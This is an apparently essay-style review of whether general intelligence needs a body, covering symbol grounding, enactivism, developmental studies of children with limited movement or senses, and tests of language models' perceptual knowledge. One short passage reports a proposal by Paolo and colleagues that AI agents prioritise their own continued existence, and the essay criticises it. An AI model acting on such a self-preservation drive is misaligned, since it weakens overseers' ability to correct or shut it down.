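Grounding is a connection between a system's internal symbols or representations and the things they are about. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used a dictionary to explain how a system could lack it. Imagine trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that gives all its definitions in Chinese. You look up a word and find a string of characters, then look up each of those and find more characters. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually crack the code, using what she knows about languages and the world. A learner with no first language would go round the dictionary forever. Harnad's argument is:

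- A system that learns symbols only through other symbols is in the same position as this learner.
- The learner never gets from the symbols to the things they are about.
- So some of a system's symbols must get their meaning from something other than symbols.

Some words can be learned from descriptions alone. In Harnad's example, a system that has learned to recognize horses and stripes through its senses can learn "zebra" from being told that it is a horse with stripes. Learning what words mean would then require grounding, but it wouldn't obviously require a body. A stationary camera and a large set of labelled photographs could provide the examples of horses and stripes, and most current language models do train on images.

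Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think that even images are unnecessary. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first circulated in 2023, asks Harnad's question about language models, which compute with long lists of numbers (vectors) rather than symbols. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding and argue that Harnad's problem concerns only one of them, whether an internal state refers to something in the world. On the kind of theory they use, a state refers to a thing if it carries information about it and the system has the state because carrying that information was useful.

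Suppose people rate a model's answers about cooking and prefer those with the right boiling times. Training then strengthens any states inside the model that track boiling times, because they track them. By this standard, those states are about boiling. Mollo and Millière think that training on text alone may have the same effect in limited domains, and that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of grounding.

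Their conclusion depends on their theory of meaning. A philosopher who thinks meaning requires conscious experience will reject the conclusion, and no test of a model's answers will change her mind. The model is connected to boiling water through raters who have boiled things, but much human knowledge is also indirect. Someone who has never been near Antarctica can still talk about it, because she is connected to it through people who have.

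### Thinking that includes the body

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch proposed a more radical view, enactivism, in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Enactivism holds that a mind arises through an organism's activity in its surroundings and is not an inner picture of a ready-made world. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro separated three claims that people in this tradition make in *Embodied Cognition* (2011).

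**Conceptualization** is the claim that an organism's body shapes or limits the concepts it can acquire. If a creature had no front or back, for instance, it might never form our concept of "in front of". This supports the view that learning some human concepts requires a body, but a creature with different concepts could still handle a wide range of tasks.

**Replacement** is the claim that interaction between body and environment can do work we would otherwise attribute to internal representation and calculation. Allen is one example, and the cricket-like robot with carefully spaced microphones is a partial one. Such cases show that a body can reduce the computation a system needs, but not that a system with plenty of computing power would need a body.

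**Constitution** is the claim that bodily processes are part of thinking, not just causes of it. If this is true of all thinking, a body is necessary by definition. Robohub's *Why intelligence requires both body and brain* gives an example from the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Experienced players turn a shape on the screen to work out where it goes, rather than only imagining it turning, because this is faster. Turning the shape in their heads would count as thinking, so supporters of constitution argue that turning it on the screen should count too. Critics reply that many things, such as breakfast, help people think without being part of their thinking.

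Even if we accept the Tetris argument, it does little to show that a machine needs a body. We count the key press as thinking because of the job it does, and a program that turned the shape by sending a command would do the same job. This is functionalist reasoning, which ignores what a system is made of. But functionalism still allows some requirements for a body. If some kinds of thinking consist in constantly adjusting sensing and movement to each other, any system that thinks in those ways needs something to sense and move with, though it doesn't have to be made of flesh.

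Enactivists often reject this reasoning because they tie mind closely to life. Almendros (2024) concludes that a language model is not an autonomous agent, partly because it is not the product of its own activity. Engineers make a model, whereas an organism continually rebuilds itself. This difference is real, but it doesn't by itself show that a system made by someone else can't be good at many different things.

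### Having something at stake

The philosopher and psychologist Anthony Chemero focuses on what organisms care about. As University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023) presents his argument, it comes to this:

- Living beings are committed to their own survival, so things matter to them.
- A language model has no body to keep alive and cares about nothing, including whether what it writes is true.
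- So language models are not intelligent in the way that humans are.

Chemero says that AI is definitely intelligent in the everyday sense of the word, so his conclusion that intelligence needs a body applies only to human intelligence.

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) apply similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence in *Position*, a paper that calls for embodied AI. They want agents to prioritize their continued existence and thereby learn the value of truth. Survival probably doesn't teach this. An animal benefits from knowing where food is, but it may also benefit from misleading its rivals about it, and people still make things up even though they have bodies and much to lose.

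In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, published in *Neuron* in April 2026, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of embodiment. External embodiment is interaction with the world, and internal embodiment is keeping track of one's own state, as the body does with temperature, blood sugar and water. They argue that AI research has concentrated on the external kind and that human-level generalisation also requires the internal kind. In *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026), Kadambi adds that today's systems face no built-in consequences, whereas an animal has to estimate risks to itself.

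Kadambi and colleagues' main example of a failure is a picture of about a dozen dots placed at the joints of a human body. People immediately see a person, but Google's Gemini 2.0 identified the dots as a constellation. Later models recognised the upright figure, but none of the models they showed, which were current in October 2025, recognised it when the picture was turned by 20 degrees. It is hard to see why a lack of hunger or fatigue would explain this. The models improved from one version to the next without acquiring such internal states, and Kadambi and colleagues expect more training and better designs to deal with such failures. Comparing two models that differ only in whether they have internal states to regulate would provide much better evidence.

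They do cite one relevant study of behaviour, in which simulated learners with internal needs helped each other only when the state of one affected the state of the other. This suggests that shared needs can produce cooperation in simple systems, but it doesn't show that general intelligence depends on such needs.

Kadambi and colleagues also require less than a living body. McNulty reports that they don't think AI has to copy human neurobiology, and UCLA Health describes their proposal as building "functional analogues" of internal states. For one test, they suggest giving a model variables for energy and temperature that change over time, then checking whether it stops to rest or look for food when doing so conflicts with its task. A strict enactivist could object that a variable named "energy" is not a need for energy. But if the model passed every test that a creature with real needs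 passes, that objection could only be about what the word "intelligence" means.

### Grounding without a body

Some researchers accept that intelligence needs a body but think a simulated one is enough. Ma and Narayanan attribute this view to Yann LeCun, who proposes that agents build their world models inside physics simulations. They go further and argue that a system needs grounding but no body of any kind. By grounding they mean a consistent link between symbols and things outside the system, whether those things are physical, like a saucepan, or abstract, like a bank balance.

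They begin with five established definitions of intelligence, including those of Legg and Hutter and of Chollet, and extract four properties that they think satisfy all five: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience. They then argue that a system without a body could have each one.

Motivation means preferring some states of the world to others, and feedback such as human ratings can supply those preferences. Ma and Narayanan regard survival as just a very long and difficult goal that an equally difficult digital goal could replace. Chemero's supporters would object that an organism's goal of staying alive is its own, while a digital agent's goal comes from whoever set it. Ma and Narayanan answer that an algorithm that cares about nothing can still be intelligent if it achieves its goals.

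As evidence of prediction, they point out that language models predict text well enough to pass the Turing test. This doesn't quite fit the property they derive from the five definitions, which is the ability to predict future states from actions. Predicting the next word of a recipe is different from predicting how a sauce will change if someone adds lemon juice, and a defender of embodiment can accept that language models do the first while doubting that they can do the second.

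Defenders of embodiment argue that understanding causality requires acting and seeing what happens, and that language models improve when they have tools that respond. They cite a famous experiment in which, as Paolo and colleagues describe it, Held and Hein (1963) put two kittens in a carousel that one kitten moved while the other only rode. Both saw the same things, but only the active kitten developed normal vision. However, both kittens had bodies, and they differed in whether they controlled what they saw. A digital agent also has that kind of control when it chooses which file to open next. Defenders can still fairly reply that acting on files teaches a system about files. Someone would have to show that those lessons carry over to physical objects such as saucepans.

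Ma and Narayanan cite programs that mastered chess and Go by trial and error as examples of learning from experience. These games have fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike most of what people have to learn.

A larger gap in the argument is that Ma and Narayanan establish the four properties one at a time, often with different systems as examples. This doesn't show that a single system without a body could have all four across a wide range of tasks. A Go program arguably has all of them within Go, and nobody considers it generally intelligent. Ma and Narayanan make a good case that some intelligence doesn't need a body, but this is harder to show for general intelligence. They also set physical intuition aside because an agent in a digital environment can manage without it. But if general intelligence is defined to include physical tasks, the agent would have to handle physical environments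 too.

They try to describe such a system as a whole in a thought experiment about an internet agent that has to earn money by a deadline. The agent sells code fixes and small software tools, compares the returns and expands whatever works best. Its human helper transfers the money, completes identity checks and gets past websites that block bots, but the agent has to come up with all the ideas.

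A defender of embodiment can object that the human helper may supply the skill being tested. Clicking through an identity check takes little skill, so the agent deserves most of the credit for the money it makes, but in a kitchen, an instruction to "fold in the egg whites" would leave the difficult part to the helper's hands. Ma and Narayanan also assume that computation and energy cost almost nothing, so their agent never has to work to keep itself running, and Chemero thinks that need is what makes things matter. They could fix this by making the agent pay for its own server.

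It is harder to fix the assumption that the agent, "if implemented optimally", could match its human helper on arbitrarily complex tasks, because the dispute is about whether a system without a body can become that capable. A coherent story of this kind can count against the claim that a body is necessary by definition, but somebody has to build the agent to refute the claim that a body is necessary for learning.

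### Every known example has a body

The argument from existing examples is popular because it doesn't require a theory of meaning or of mind. It fails as a proof, since every example also eats, but its supporters can offer it as evidence:

- Every agreed example of general intelligence has a body.
- If all the known examples of something share a trait, the trait is probably necessary.
- So general intelligence probably requires a body.

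*NeuroAI and Beyond* adds the intelligent behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees to the case, and describes a clear evolutionary continuity between such behaviour and our own. These animals are not independent examples, though, because they all inherited their bodies from ancestors that already had them. Evolution could not have produced a thinker without a body, since only organisms that survive and reproduce can evolve.

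Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let $N$ be the hypothesis that general intelligence needs a body, and $E$ the observation that every intelligent being produced by evolution has one. Then

$$\frac{P(N\mid E)}{P(\neg N\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid N)}{P(E\mid \neg N)}\times\frac{P(N)}{P(\neg N)}$$

Evolution only makes things with bodies, so we were certain to observe $E$ whether or not intelligence needs a body. Both probabilities in the middle fraction are therefore 1, and the odds on $N$ stay the same no matter how many animals we add.

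The octopus is the most interesting of the animals because its brain diverged from ours more than 500 million years ago, as the Donders Institute notes. Its brain is laid out differently from ours, which is good evidence that intelligence doesn't require a humanlike layout. But octopuses and humans both have bodies, so comparing them can't show whether intelligence requires one.

A trait may be unnecessary even if it evolved several times independently. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved powered flight separately, all by flapping their wings. Airplanes fly without flapping, which someone in 1900 would not have predicted from those examples alone.

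The word "body" also changes meaning between the premise and the conclusion. All the examples have living bodies, but *NeuroAI and Beyond* counts simulated systems as embodied, and Paolo and colleagues include a network router that learns from the traffic it manages. If the examples supported anything, they would support a requirement for a living body, which is much stricter than what either paper proposes.

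Another problem is that the premise covers only *agreed* examples. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, point out that there is no accepted objective test for AGI, and argue that a system that worked only with language would not convince people. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* similarly argues that Turing's test must be insufficient because language models have passed it by many measures. That may well be right, but if people won't accept any system without a body as an example, every agreed example will have a body, however capable the other systems become.

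Useful evidence has to come from cases where the body, or what it can do, varies. AI systems are one source, although they aren't fully independent of the human case because they are trained on human writing. People who have been blind or barely able to move since birth are another.

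## Testing the claim on people with limited movement or senses

If people must act on the world to learn to think, those who have always been able to do very little should think less well. Researchers have studied this in infants who can't crawl yet, children whose muscles are too weak for walking, and people who are blind or deaf. They got the idea of comparing active and passive learners partly from an experiment on kittens.

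### The kittens in the carousel

In Held and Hein's 1963 carousel experiment, only the kittens that walked controlled what they saw. According to *Rediscovering Richard Held*, the kittens grew up in the dark and spent three hours a day in the lit carousel for eight weeks. Held and Hein then tested them on a "visual cliff", a glass-topped table with a surface just under the glass on one side and far below it on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the apparent drop, but the others showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

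In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether passive kittens could see the drop but were too timid or clumsy to react. They covered one eye at a time, so that each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed it with the other. Since the same kittens both passed and failed, timidity can't explain the result. In another experiment, kittens that had only ridden were later allowed to walk, and they learned to stretch out their paws towards an approaching surface, though it took them longer than usual.

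Other researchers had trouble replicating the original result. In 1988, Walk and colleagues gave some passive kittens toy cars to watch, and these kittens learned to recognise the drop without walking. The researchers suggested that walking may have helped Held and Hein's active kittens mainly by making them pay attention. In any case, the experiment tested whether kittens could use their eyes to guide their movements, which is very different from reasoning.

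### What crawling does for infants

Infants provide a natural comparison because they start to crawl at different ages. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) reviews studies that compare infants of the same age with different amounts of crawling experience. Many of these studies use a game in which the experimenter hides a toy in one location several times, then hides it in a second location while the infant watches. Young infants often keep searching the first location.

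Kermoian and Campos played this game with infants who were all eight and a half months old. When the infants had to wait three seconds before searching, 76% of those with at least nine weeks' experience of crawling or using a baby walker looked in the right place, compared with 13% of those who had never moved around by themselves. But infants who dragged themselves along on their bellies did no better than infants who couldn't crawl. Kermoian and Campos suggested that belly crawling takes so much effort that infants have little attention left for their surroundings.

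Infants who crawl early may differ from others in ways unrelated to crawling. To rule this out, Uchiyama and colleagues randomly assigned infants to drive a small motorised cart with a joystick or go without. The drivers became more sensitive to the visual signs that they were moving. Dahl and colleagues then found that driving also made infants warier of heights, which they measured by comparing heart rates over the deep and shallow sides of a visual cliff. This is good evidence that moving around causes some of the changes that follow crawling. When Anderson and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had finished the same kind of experiment for the hiding game.

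Even wariness of heights may not require moving around. Some infants in Dahl's control group showed signs of it though they had never moved around by themselves. Anderson and colleagues conclude that infants could get the relevant experience in other ways, and that crawling matters because it makes that experience almost inevitable.

Foreman and colleagues studied the effects of movement and control separately in older children. They showed four- to six-year-olds where objects were in a large room. Some children walked around by themselves, some walked while an adult led them, and some rode in a wheelchair that an adult pushed. Half of the children in wheelchairs told the adult where to go. Later, the children who had chosen their own route were best at finding the objects, whether they had walked or ridden. For this task, choosing the route mattered more than walking, and a system without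 legs could also choose a route.

### Spina bifida and brain injury

Children who start to crawl very late provide a harder test. In spina bifida, the spine doesn't close properly before birth, which often weakens the legs. Campos and colleagues tested seven infants with the condition every month until two months after they began to crawl. The infants started crawling at between 8.5 and 13.5 months old. In each trial, they had to find a toy hidden in one of two places. They succeeded in 14% of trials before they could crawl and in 64% afterwards.

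The improvement is large, but there were only seven infants, and they were also getting older. Age alone is a less likely explanation because they started crawling at different ages, though a delay in the nervous system could have held back both crawling and searching. Their first score was also lower than the half they would have got right by picking one of the two places at random, so they probably didn't search at all in many trials. Crawling may have made them more eager to search rather than better at working out where the toy was.

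A second study, by Rivera, also followed seven infants with spina bifida, who began to crawl at 19.6 months on average. After they began crawling, they improved at following an adult's pointing and gaze, and at recognising a shape when its size, colour and orientation changed. This suggests that late crawlers can catch up on these skills, but the study has the same problems as the first.

Many children with spina bifida also have hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, which can affect thinking directly. Bartonek, Guariglia and Piccardi (2021) show in *Locomotion and Topographical Working Memory in Children* how hard it is to separate the effect of hydrocephalus from that of not walking. They tested 31 children with a severe form of spina bifida, 10 with arthrogryposis (stiff joints from birth) and 120 typically developing children. An experimenter walked across a series of squares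 on the floor, and the child had to repeat the route on foot or in a wheelchair.

After the researchers adjusted for age, the children with disabilities remembered shorter routes than the others. Bartonek and colleagues take this as evidence that exploring the environment is important for this kind of memory. But the children who always used wheelchairs did about as well as those who walked outdoors, remembering routes that averaged 4.07 and 4.06 squares respectively. If a lack of walking had caused the difference, the wheelchair users should have done worse.

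The wheelchair users did worse than the outdoor walkers on a test of visual reasoning, but 13 of the 14 wheelchair users had hydrocephalus that needed draining, compared with three of the eight children with spina bifida who could walk outdoors. The gap could therefore come from the hydrocephalus, the lack of walking, or both.

*Spatial Cognition in Children With Physical Disability* (Farran, Critten and colleagues, 2021) studied a larger group of 53 children with physical disabilities and learning difficulties. Thirty-four used a wheelchair and 19 could get around without one. The children matched rotated pictures, programmed a cartoon robot to follow a route, and learned their way through a virtual maze. The researchers compared them with typically developing children who had similar scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning.

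The children with disabilities mostly did about as well as their non-verbal reasoning predicted, except that wheelchair users did worse than expected at matching rotated pictures. Farran and colleagues conclude that in children with both physical disabilities and learning difficulties, the physical disability adds very little to the effect of the learning difficulties on spatial skill.

The researchers compared these children with others who had the same level of non-verbal reasoning, which would hide any loss of reasoning caused by years of restricted movement. Nearly all the wheelchair users also had cerebral palsy, which results from early brain damage. The study suggests that a lack of movement has no large additional effect on spatial skill, but it can't show how much movement contributed to the children's reasoning in general.

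### Children who have never crawled or walked

Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) allows a cleaner comparison. It is a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Sensation remains normal, according to *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019). Untreated children with type 1, the most severe of the common forms, never learn to sit. Those with type 2 can sit but can't walk.

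Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière (2014), in *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition*, describe three studies of children with spinal muscular atrophy type 2 who had never crawled, walked or driven a motorised wheelchair. In the first, 12 children with an average age of 30 months watched an experimenter hide an object under one of several cups on a tray and then turn the tray halfway round. The children found the object as often as healthy children of the same age.

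The second study compared 14 children with SMA with 14 healthy children on a harder game, in which the experimenter moved the object out of sight among three hiding places. The children with SMA did better. In the third study, 12 French-speaking children with SMA understood spatial words as well as a control group and produced them better, especially the French for "in front of" and "behind", which children usually find difficult.

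These results are strong evidence against the claim that a child must move around to learn to think about space. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière conclude that moving around is neither sufficient nor necessary for developing these skills. The small samples matter less here than they would for measuring an average effect, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity.

The children's *better* scores are harder to interpret. Weak muscles slow a child's reach, and in the hiding game a slower child has more time to think before committing to an answer. Polido and colleagues raise a similar concern. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière favor the explanation that the children paid closer attention. They point out that the children were slower to start reaching in the first trial but not the second, so weakness can't be the whole reason.

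They also suggest that the children learned by getting other people to do things. A child who can't fetch a ball can ask her father for the one behind the chair and see whether he finds it. This gives her a strong reason to learn the word "behind" and shows her what happens when someone follows her instruction. Although she has had much less practice at moving than other children, she may have had plenty at controlling events. An AI agent with a human helper has similar control, although the child also sees and touches the ball when it arrives.

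Von Gontard and colleagues ran a larger study that covered more of what people mean by intelligence. They tested 96 children and adolescents with SMA aged 6 to 18, including 18 with type 1, and compared them with unaffected siblings and other healthy children. The group with SMA had normal intelligence, the adolescents with SMA scored higher than the healthy adolescents, and scores didn't differ between the three types of the disease. However, 128 of the 261 patients in the original sample had died, most of them with type 1, and some of the surviving type 1 patients were close to type 2. The study therefore provides little evidence about the most severely affected children.

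### The most severe cases

Studies that include more children with type 1 SMA have found more problems. Polido and colleagues reviewed nine studies of SMA, of which three reported normal cognition, three above-average results on some measures, and three below-average results. Two of the last three are less convincing because one relied on interviews with parents and carers about everyday independence and had no control group, and the other included only three children with SMA.

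The best of the three studies tested 12 children with type 1, aged three to nine, using an eye tracker so that they could answer by looking instead of using their hands. They matched pictures, colours, letters and numbers. They did as well as healthy children when matching identical pictures, but were slower and less accurate on the three harder tasks. It is hard to attribute this difference to a lack of movement, because the children had also had far fewer chances to speak and some may have been unfamiliar with the eye tracker.

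Some cases are much worse. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a girl and a boy who both had IQ scores of 40 or below. Brain scans showed slightly enlarged fluid-filled spaces in both children, and abnormal white matter in the boy. Yang and colleagues also warn that movement and speech problems can make such children seem less able than they are. They cite a study of 22 children with type 1, which found that the disease badly affected speech but not the understanding of grammar.

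New drugs let many children with type 1 survive and move more. In *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026) studied 32 treated children aged 18 to 30 months, using a standard developmental test that separately scores thinking, language, fine motor skill (small hand movements) and gross motor skill (large body movements). The typical gross motor score was 1, the lowest possible, yet 18 of the 32 children scored in the normal range for thinking.

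Children with better hand skills also had better scores for thinking and language. The correlations were 0.65 for thinking and 0.75 for language, where 1 would mean the children ranked in exactly the same order on both measures. Overall motor function had no clear relationship with thinking, and the link with hand skill remained after Biagi and colleagues adjusted for it.

One explanation is that handling objects helps children learn, which would fit the result for children with type 2, who can't walk but can usually pick things up. But the researchers measured hand skill and thinking at the same age, so they can't tell which affected the other, or whether something else affected both. Tests of thinking for two-year-olds often involve handling toys, so a child with weak hands may lose points on a problem she understands. Hand skill was linked to language at least as strongly as to thinking,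 which is a little surprising if using their hands mainly helps children learn about objects. The disease could also affect the hands, the muscles used for speech and perhaps the brain.

To separate these explanations, researchers could give some of the children a device that lets them move objects with their eyes, and later test all the children on problems that require no hand movements. If those with the device did better, that would be evidence that acting on objects helps children learn, even when they don't use their hands.

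### Learning without sight or hearing

People born blind can learn about colour only from other people or by reasoning. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to name yellow as the colour of a banana, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. The philosopher John Locke had thought almost the opposite, that blind people might memorise facts about colour but would not understand it.

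For example, both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars were. They also made similar predictions about objects the researchers had invented, and gave similar explanations for why things have the colours they do. Someone who had only memorised a list of colours couldn't have made these predictions about invented objects. Language can therefore teach people a good deal about something they have never sensed. It doesn't follow that they know what yellow looks like, or that a language model can learn as much about colour from text.

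Blind people can still hear and touch, so some writers have looked to deafblind people for a more extreme case. Agüera y Arcas suggested in 2021 that the education of deafblind children shows how far language can make up for missing senses. Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev, in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, reply that these children learned through the senses they still had, especially touch.

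Their main example is the Zagorsk experiment in the Soviet Union, in which four deafblind students graduated in psychology from Moscow State University. Its supporters claimed that the students had been completely deaf and blind from birth, and that teachers had formed their minds from nothing. According to Efimov and colleagues, all four lost their sight and hearing after learning to speak, and each still had some hearing or sight. David Dubrovsky was one of the main critics of the experiment at the time, so this is one side's account. If it is accurate, the experiment provides no evidence about people who have been deafblind since birth.

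Helen Keller, the American author and activist, lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. By that age most children have walked, handled many objects and heard a lot of speech. Her education shows that someone can reach a very high intellectual level without sight or hearing after infancy. It doesn't show that language alone is enough, because her teacher spelled words into her hand while she touched the things they named.

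The examples don't support Efimov and colleagues' further conclusion that AGI will also need physical interaction with the world. Deafblind children learn through touch because it is the best sense they have for learning. Their success shows that touch can be enough for a learner with a human brain and a good teacher, but not what a learner with a different kind of brain and far more text would need.

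### What no study has taken away

These studies make it very unlikely that a person has to walk, crawl or see to become intelligent. They don't show whether a person has to act on the world at all. Every child with type 2 SMA in the hiding games could sit up and reach for a cup. Even a child who can barely move feels a blanket, gets hungry, and notices when someone turns her over. She can usually move her eyes, and when she cries or looks at something, other people respond.

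No group of children lacks all of this. Babies with a form of SMA rarer and more severe than type 1 are extremely weak at birth, but they don't live beyond six months. Nobody could ethically create such a group, so the human evidence probably can't tell us whether a small amount of action is necessary or only helpful.

Because of how they evolved, human brains may need certain kinds of bodily experience to develop normally, just as a kitten's vision may suffer if it never controls what it sees. A machine that learns in another way might not need that experience. Evolution may also have given children a head start in learning about objects and space, so a child who learns a lot from very little action doesn't show that a machine without that head start could do the same.

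Unlike all these people, a language model has no sense of touch, no inner bodily sense and no evolved brain, but it has read far more than any person could. Even if such a model can think, Chalmers could be right that a person born without any senses would never come to think. Researchers have to test systems without bodies to find out what such systems can learn.

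## Testing what language models know about the physical world

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen either island, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

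Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, use this octopus to stand for a language model that has learned only from text. It can manage small talk, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can plausibly reply "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in similar exchanges. Then a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what "stick" or "bear" refers to.

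The story supports two separate conclusions. The first is that a system that receives only words can't learn meaning, given Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation between words and something outside language. This is close to Harnad's argument about symbol grounding, and test scores can't refute it. The second is a prediction that such a system will fail a sufficiently sensitive test, however much text it reads, because some tasks require it to connect words to things.

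Bender and Koller typed the bear emergency into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Any current chatbot will give sensible advice. This is weaker evidence against the prediction than it seems, because the internet has plenty of advice about bears, and a good answer may need no connection to actual bears. Bender and Koller also exempt systems trained on more than plain text, such as photographs paired with descriptions. Most current models are trained on more than text, so the argument no longer applies to them directly.

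In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the definition and argue that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, which is how a system's internal states relate to one another. For instance, part of what "simmer" means is that simmering is hotter than warming and gentler than boiling. A text-only model could learn a great deal of this kind of meaning.

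Researchers can find out what models have learned without settling that dispute. They can compare a model's judgements or internal states with people's, or give it problems that depend on how the world works.

### Words for colours and directions

Colour is a convenient test because psychologists have measured how similar different colours look to people. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) studied three models trained only on text, including BERT, an early model from Google. The researchers compared each model's internal representations of every pair of words from a list of 18 common colour words, and checked whether the pairs most similar in the model also looked most similar to people.

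The researchers put the colour words into plain sentences such as "the red skirt is there". In BERT's best layer, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.24 out of a possible 1. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the correlations were no longer statistically significant. Counting which words appear near each colour word gave correlations of up to 0.17. Ordinary sentences therefore contain some information about how colours look, but these models extracted it only roughly. BERT placed violet near purple and lavender and far from olive, but the finer order within such groups didn't reliably match people's.

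Later models did this for other senses too. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) asked GPT models to judge the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, tastes, consonants, loudness levels and timbres (what makes a violin sound different from a flute). Their answers correlated with people's in all six cases and reproduced the colour wheel. The paper treats this as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. That is reasonable for the models trained only on text, but GPT-4 was also trained on images, so its colour judgements don't show what text alone can teach.

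A model might get all these relations right and still be unable to say which thing in front of it is red. Patel and Pavlick (2022) came closer to testing this ability in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*. They wrote out small grid worlds as text, gave each model a few examples of what a word such as "left" referred to, and then tested it on related words such as "right". The smaller models did poorly. The largest, a version of GPT-3, learned the words it was taught and also correctly used several it was not taught.

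If that result holds more widely, the octopus is better placed to learn what words mean than Bender and Koller suggest. After years of listening in on the cable, it would know how hundreds of words relate to one another, and being shown a few sticks and coconuts might help it work out what many of the other words mean. But a grid of text characters is a very small world, and results from it are weak evidence about pans or bears.

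### Do vision and language models become alike?

Bender and Koller also imagine a learner that has English text and many photographs but isn't told which text goes with which photograph. They think it could never answer "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" But if the words "dog", "lead" and "park" occur together in the text much as dogs, leads and parks do in the photographs, the learner could try to match the two patterns to work out which words refer to which things.

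Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that the patterns do match, and match better as models improve. Their hypothesis is that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. They tested it with 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia:

- For each picture, a vision model finds the ten other pictures that it represents as most similar.
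- For that picture's caption, a language model finds the ten most similar captions.
- The score is the share of the ten that the two lists have in common, averaged over all the pictures.

Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. Language models that predicted text better scored higher, but the best score was only 0.16, or fewer than two matches out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this agreement is strong or weak.

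*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to think it is weak. In a small collection, both models may match one car with another because there is nothing closer. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. With 15 million pairs, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which was still far above chance, and agreement held up when each list grew in proportion to the collection. The two kinds of model therefore agree about broad categories but arrange the details differently.

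Koepke and colleagues also found that the newest language models no longer scored higher than slightly older ones. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace part of this to poor captions. With careful, detailed captions, stronger language models did match vision models more closely. The best-matched models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between two vision models or two language models. But Herbst and colleagues also used only 1,024 pairs at a time, so their higher scores don't resolve the objection about detail. They also found that agreement with vision models went along with better results on science questions but not on mathematics problems, which suggests that a language model can improve at some tasks without becoming more like a vision model.

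Similar patterns might also be a side effect with no influence on what a model does. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested this with a text-only model and a vision-language model. The researchers took the direction that makes the text-only model more likely to produce a certain word, rotated it to fit the vision-language model, and added it to that model's internal representation of one region of an image. The vision-language model then reported a different object in that region. This is better evidence than a similarity score because it shows that a structure learned from text can affect what another model reports seeing. To find the rotation, however, the researchers needed a set of words whose directions they already knew in both models.

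As with the grid worlds, somebody had to supply a few connections before the rest could be found. Researchers have matched images and words without starting from any known pairs. But Koepke and colleagues report that this has worked only in restricted settings, such as collections with 100 categories, and that the methods don't scale to realistic data. So Bender and Koller may have been too pessimistic about how many connections a learner needs, but nobody has shown that a learner can do without them in a world as varied as ours.

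### Rating words by sense and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models and people on a much larger part of the vocabulary, about 4,400 words from "flower" to "justice". It used 18 features on which people had already rated these words in large surveys. Seven of them, such as how pleasant something is or how easy it is to imagine, don't mention a particular sense or movement. Six measure how much people experience something through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. The other five measure how much people experience it by moving the hands and arms, the feet and legs, the torso, the mouth and throat, or the rest of the head.

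The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned from text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images. They had to change one phrase because a model would answer that it had no body when asked how much it experienced a flower by smelling. They instead asked how much *human beings* experience a flower that way.

People don't fully agree with one another about such things, so Xu and colleagues compared each model's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. The table counts the features on which they found no credible evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

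| Model | Learned from images | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Altogether, the models met the standard in 16 of 28 non-sensory comparisons, 4 of 24 sensory ones and 2 of 20 motor ones. This is the best-known evidence that models learn less about the body from language than about anything else. But all six sensory and motor successes came from GPT-4, a large difference between models that the totals don't show.

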